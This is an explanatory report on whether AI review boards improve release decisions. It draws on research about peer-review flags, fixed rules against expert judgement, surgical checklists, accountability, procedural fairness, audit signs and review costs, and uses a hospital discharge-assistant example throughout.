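As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure whether AI review boards make systems safer or prevent harmful releases. Researchers would need comparable systems that did and didn't go through review, and few organisations would volunteer to skip it. Published advice relies heavily on agreement among experts. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, for instance, consolidates recommendations supported by at least two of the articles it reviewed. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, calls for more testing of governance practices and for ways to measure how well they work.

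The closest study concerns research papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,857 papers that reviewers at ICLR, a large AI conference, had flagged for ethical concerns and that were then rejected or withdrawn. The researchers matched 446 resubmissions to these papers. In 217 resubmissions, the authors made no visible change related to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly reworded the paper. Only 76 (17%) changed the methods or procedures in question, for example by removing identifying details from data or adding a safety evaluation. Authors often offered concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection.

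The flags may have had more influence than this suggests, because authors who abandoned a project left no later version to compare. They may have had less influence, because some of the 76 might have changed anyway and the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers.

A company's review board usually has more power than a conference's reviewers, because a refused team normally has to return to the same board. A rejected author can submit to another conference, whose reviewers may never learn of the concern. The result is therefore most worrying for organisations where teams can choose their reviewers or ignore them.

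### Fixed rules against expert judgement

Testable criteria have better support from other fields. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health or behaviour with those of a fixed rule or formula. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did clearly better in a third to nearly half of the studies and clearly worse in 6% to 16%.

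Hiring shows a similar gap. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues reported in 2013 that when employers combined test scores and interview ratings by formula, the results correlated at about 0.44 with later job performance. When experts combined the same kind of information using their own judgment, the correlation was about 0.28. A formula always gives the same fact the same weight, whereas an expert may weigh it differently from one candidate to the next.

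The discharge assistant suits a fixed rule because the hospital has plenty of records. A frontier developer releases only a few models a year, each different from the last, and has no records of past catastrophes from which to derive a formula. It can still set in advance how to weigh its test results, which would at least make its decisions more consistent.

The evidence on checklists is more mixed. A 2009 study by Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. David Urbach and colleagues later studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, that had adopted checklists as the province began requiring hospitals to report their use. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, even though the study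 covered more than 200,000 operations.

Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve, or other changes may have helped the first eight hospitals. Some surgical teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt. A company that adopts a release checklist because a regulator expects one could easily do the same.

### Having to answer for a decision

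Reasons and appeals make a board accountable for its decisions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the psychological research and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to someone they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

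An outside appeal body fits these conditions fairly well if the board knows about it before seeing the test results. An executive who wants to launch the product does not, because everyone knows which answer the executive wants. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. The participants were professionals making a complicated business decision, which is closer to an AI release decision than most laboratory tasks are.

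Having to give reasons may not improve a decision. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023) report this result in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. Their finding is the strongest evidence against the idea that a board will think better because it has to write a refusal letter, though the letter may still be useful to the people who read it.

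*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament that supports that distinction. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. The researchers scored some forecasters only on accuracy, some only on the quality of their process, and others on both. The process score depended partly on how useful other forecasters found a participant's written explanations.

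The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored them by squared error, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% on yes/no questions scores 0.5. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the group judged on process 0.33. On yes/no questions, always giving the right answer a probability of about 63% would score 0.28, and about 59% would score 0.33. But explanations from the people judged on process did more to improve other people's forecasts.

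A separate group that was not accountable to anyone scored 0.41. That comparison is weaker because the groups were not well matched, and the unaccountable group also received no training or feedback.

The benefit of judging people by how they decide, rather than by the outcome, may depend on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability helped with simple judgements but lost its advantage when the clues had to be interpreted together. Release decisions often require that kind of interpretation. For example, a coding agent's internet access may be harmless unless the agent also holds passwords.

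*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, supports the same conclusion. It found no significant difference overall, but performance was better under outcome accountability by about half a standard deviation on complex tasks, and under process accountability by nearly a full standard deviation on simple tasks. These figures are unreliable because results varied enormously between experiments and the paper classes thinking up new products as a simple task. It also lists the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a copying error.

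Review boards are also harder to judge by outcomes than the forecasters were, because nobody learns what a refused model would have done. The forecasters learned what happened whatever they had predicted. A board could therefore keep a perfect record by refusing every model. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe a related problem, in which a correct warning looks mistaken because people acted on it and prevented the harm.

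A board could get some of the benefit by recording forecasts about the systems it approves. For instance, before the discharge assistant goes into use, each member could estimate how many serious omissions doctors will find in the first 1,000 drafts. Over several years, the organisation would learn whose judgement to trust, at least about approvals.

### Why people accept a refusal

Research on procedural fairness gives clearer results, but they are about whether people accept decisions rather than whether the decisions are accurate. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, 179 students did a task for which the experimenter set the goals. Some could comment before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest. But even those who commented afterwards, when they could no longer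 change anything, rated it as fairer than those who had no say did.

Giving reasons for a decision can affect people's behaviour as well as their opinions. Jerald Greenberg studied a manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants in the late 1980s. Managers explained the cut fully and sympathetically at one plant and said little at the other. Employee theft increased less at the plant that received the full explanation. Because the study compared only one plant of each kind, other differences between them could explain part of the result.

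John Shaw and colleagues pooled 54 samples in 2003 and found that explanations had strong effects, particularly after bad news. Excuses, which blame circumstances ("the regulator left us no choice"), worked better than justifications, which defend the decision itself. A board that wrote its refusals to keep teams happy would therefore make excuses, which give an appeal body very little to check.

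An AI product team has more at stake than a student in an experiment and knows far more about the decision, so politeness alone may not satisfy it. Even so, an organisation shouldn't treat a team's satisfaction as evidence of a good decision, because the students' ratings rose without any improvement in the goals they received.

### Finding the bad decisions

Reviewers often miss serious faults in other people's work. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, and training barely improved their results on the other two. A review board that reads only the project team's report is similarly likely to miss serious faults.

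Specific rules help because people know what to look for. Anthropic found four shortfalls in its first year under its own policy, which is direct evidence of this from a frontier developer, though it is only one case.

Problems that get past the review may go unnoticed until outsiders find them. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 publicly reported AI incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24. That figure probably understates how many problems organisations catch, because they seldom publicise the ones they fix internally.

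The same study reports at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring requirement in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Much of that gap may come from the method, because the researchers counted internal detection as part of the evidence that monitoring existed. In 57.5% of all the incidents, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system. Many organisations can act once they know about a fault, so earlier detection could prevent some of the harm.

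### Procedures that protect the organisation

An appeal procedure can benefit an organisation without helping the people who use it. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) traces how internal grievance procedures for discrimination complaints spread among US employers. Personnel specialists promoted the procedures as protection against lawsuits when there was still little sign that courts would give them weight. Employers adopted them, and judges gradually began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment.

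In 1998, the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims. An employer had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available. Edelman and colleagues showed that having a grievance procedure could help an employer in court whether or not the procedure protected anyone, but they did not show that such procedures were useless.

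Later research suggests such procedures can do harm. Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev reported in 2016 that in the five years after US companies introduced formal grievance systems, the representation of white women and most minority groups among managers fell by 3% to 11%. They suggest that managers retaliated against people who complained. Firms that adopted the systems may have differed in other ways. An employee who objects to an approval the manager wants is a closer parallel to these cases than a team that disputes a test result, since the team isn't accusing its manager of discrimination.

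AI review could go the same way if regulators or courts treated having a board as proof of care. The board might meet every week, keep minutes and sign each approval, but see a system only after the company has announced its launch date. It might read a summary written by the project team, or attach conditions that nobody checks. In a June 2026 survey of 134 senior compliance leaders by Ethisphere, which sells compliance services, nearly 75% reported having a written policy on AI use, but only 28% reported any monitoring or auditing of that use.

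Outside scrutiny may narrow such gaps. *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution?* (Lu, 2026) describes research on 1,704 US public companies in which insincere ethical language predicted weaker social performance. The link was weaker at companies under stronger monitoring.

### Records of a working review

An auditor can look for signs that a review changes decisions, though each has more than one explanation:

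| Record | Possible sign that the review exists only on paper | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, deferrals and conditions | None in a year | Teams drop weak proposals early |
| Changes between proposal and deployment | Teams change only the documents | Proposals already met the criteria |
| Waivers | Many, with repeated renewals | A criterion is too strict |
| Appeals and reversals | No appeals, or none that succeed | The board decides well and explains itself clearly |
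| Decisions changed after a challenge | None | People raised their concerns informally |
| Faults found after approval | Faults that the criteria should have caught | The system changed after the test |

Lu reports from a continuing survey of 533 AI practitioners that people often notice problems early but deal with them "sideways" instead of raising them formally, though the article gives no figures. Lu suggests that directors ask how many concerns staff escalated last year and what changed as a result. Lu also suggests asking who can stop a launch and when someone last did, which matches parts of the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

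An auditor would learn more from reading a sample of cases than from the totals. The method Nishi and colleagues used on papers would work here too. For each concern the board raised, the auditor would compare the system as proposed with the system as deployed and record whether the team fixed the problem, reworded a document or did nothing.

An organisation could also test its board with planted faults, as the BMJ study tested its reviewers. The hospital might prepare a proposal with test results from an older version of the software. If the board approves it, the hospital learns that the board can miss this kind of fault, which years of successful launches might not reveal. Board members should know that such tests happen, and somebody has to make sure the fake proposal never leads to a real deployment.

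### What the review costs

Figures on the cost of AI review boards are scarce, but ethics boards for medical research offer a rough comparison. Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues estimated in 2005 that running them cost a median of about $740,000 a year at 63 US academic medical centres, ranging from roughly $170,000 to $4.7 million. A hospital's AI board would handle far fewer cases, but it might do more testing of its own.

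Testing is likely to take much more time than writing reasons or deciding appeals. Two doctors each checked 1,100 summaries across the two versions of the discharge assistant, which took about 367 hours at ten minutes a check. Writing the refusal letter and deciding the appeal might have taken another ten hours. If the assistant saves doctors five minutes per discharge, the hospital recovers the checking time after about 4,400 discharges, or less than five months at 1,000 a month.

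Tetlock and Mellers warn that people judged on their process may put their effort into looking rigorous, and that accountability can make them averse to risk. If only refusals need written reasons, reviewers can save time by approving. Requiring written reasons for approvals of high-risk systems as well would remove that incentive but add paperwork.

Delaying a release can also cause harm, and the hospital can't yet tell whether its own delay was worthwhile. Between the refusal in March and the approval in May, doctors wrote about 2,000 summaries without the assistant. At the corrected rate of three omissions in 600, version 2.3 would have made serious omissions in about ten drafts. If doctors working alone make such omissions in 0.2% of summaries, they made about four, and the refusal prevented about six. If their rate is 1%, they made about 20, and the refusal added about ten, or more if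 doctors would have caught some of the assistant's omissions while editing the drafts. The hospital could estimate the doctors' rate by scoring 600 of their own summaries the same way, which would take another 200 hours.
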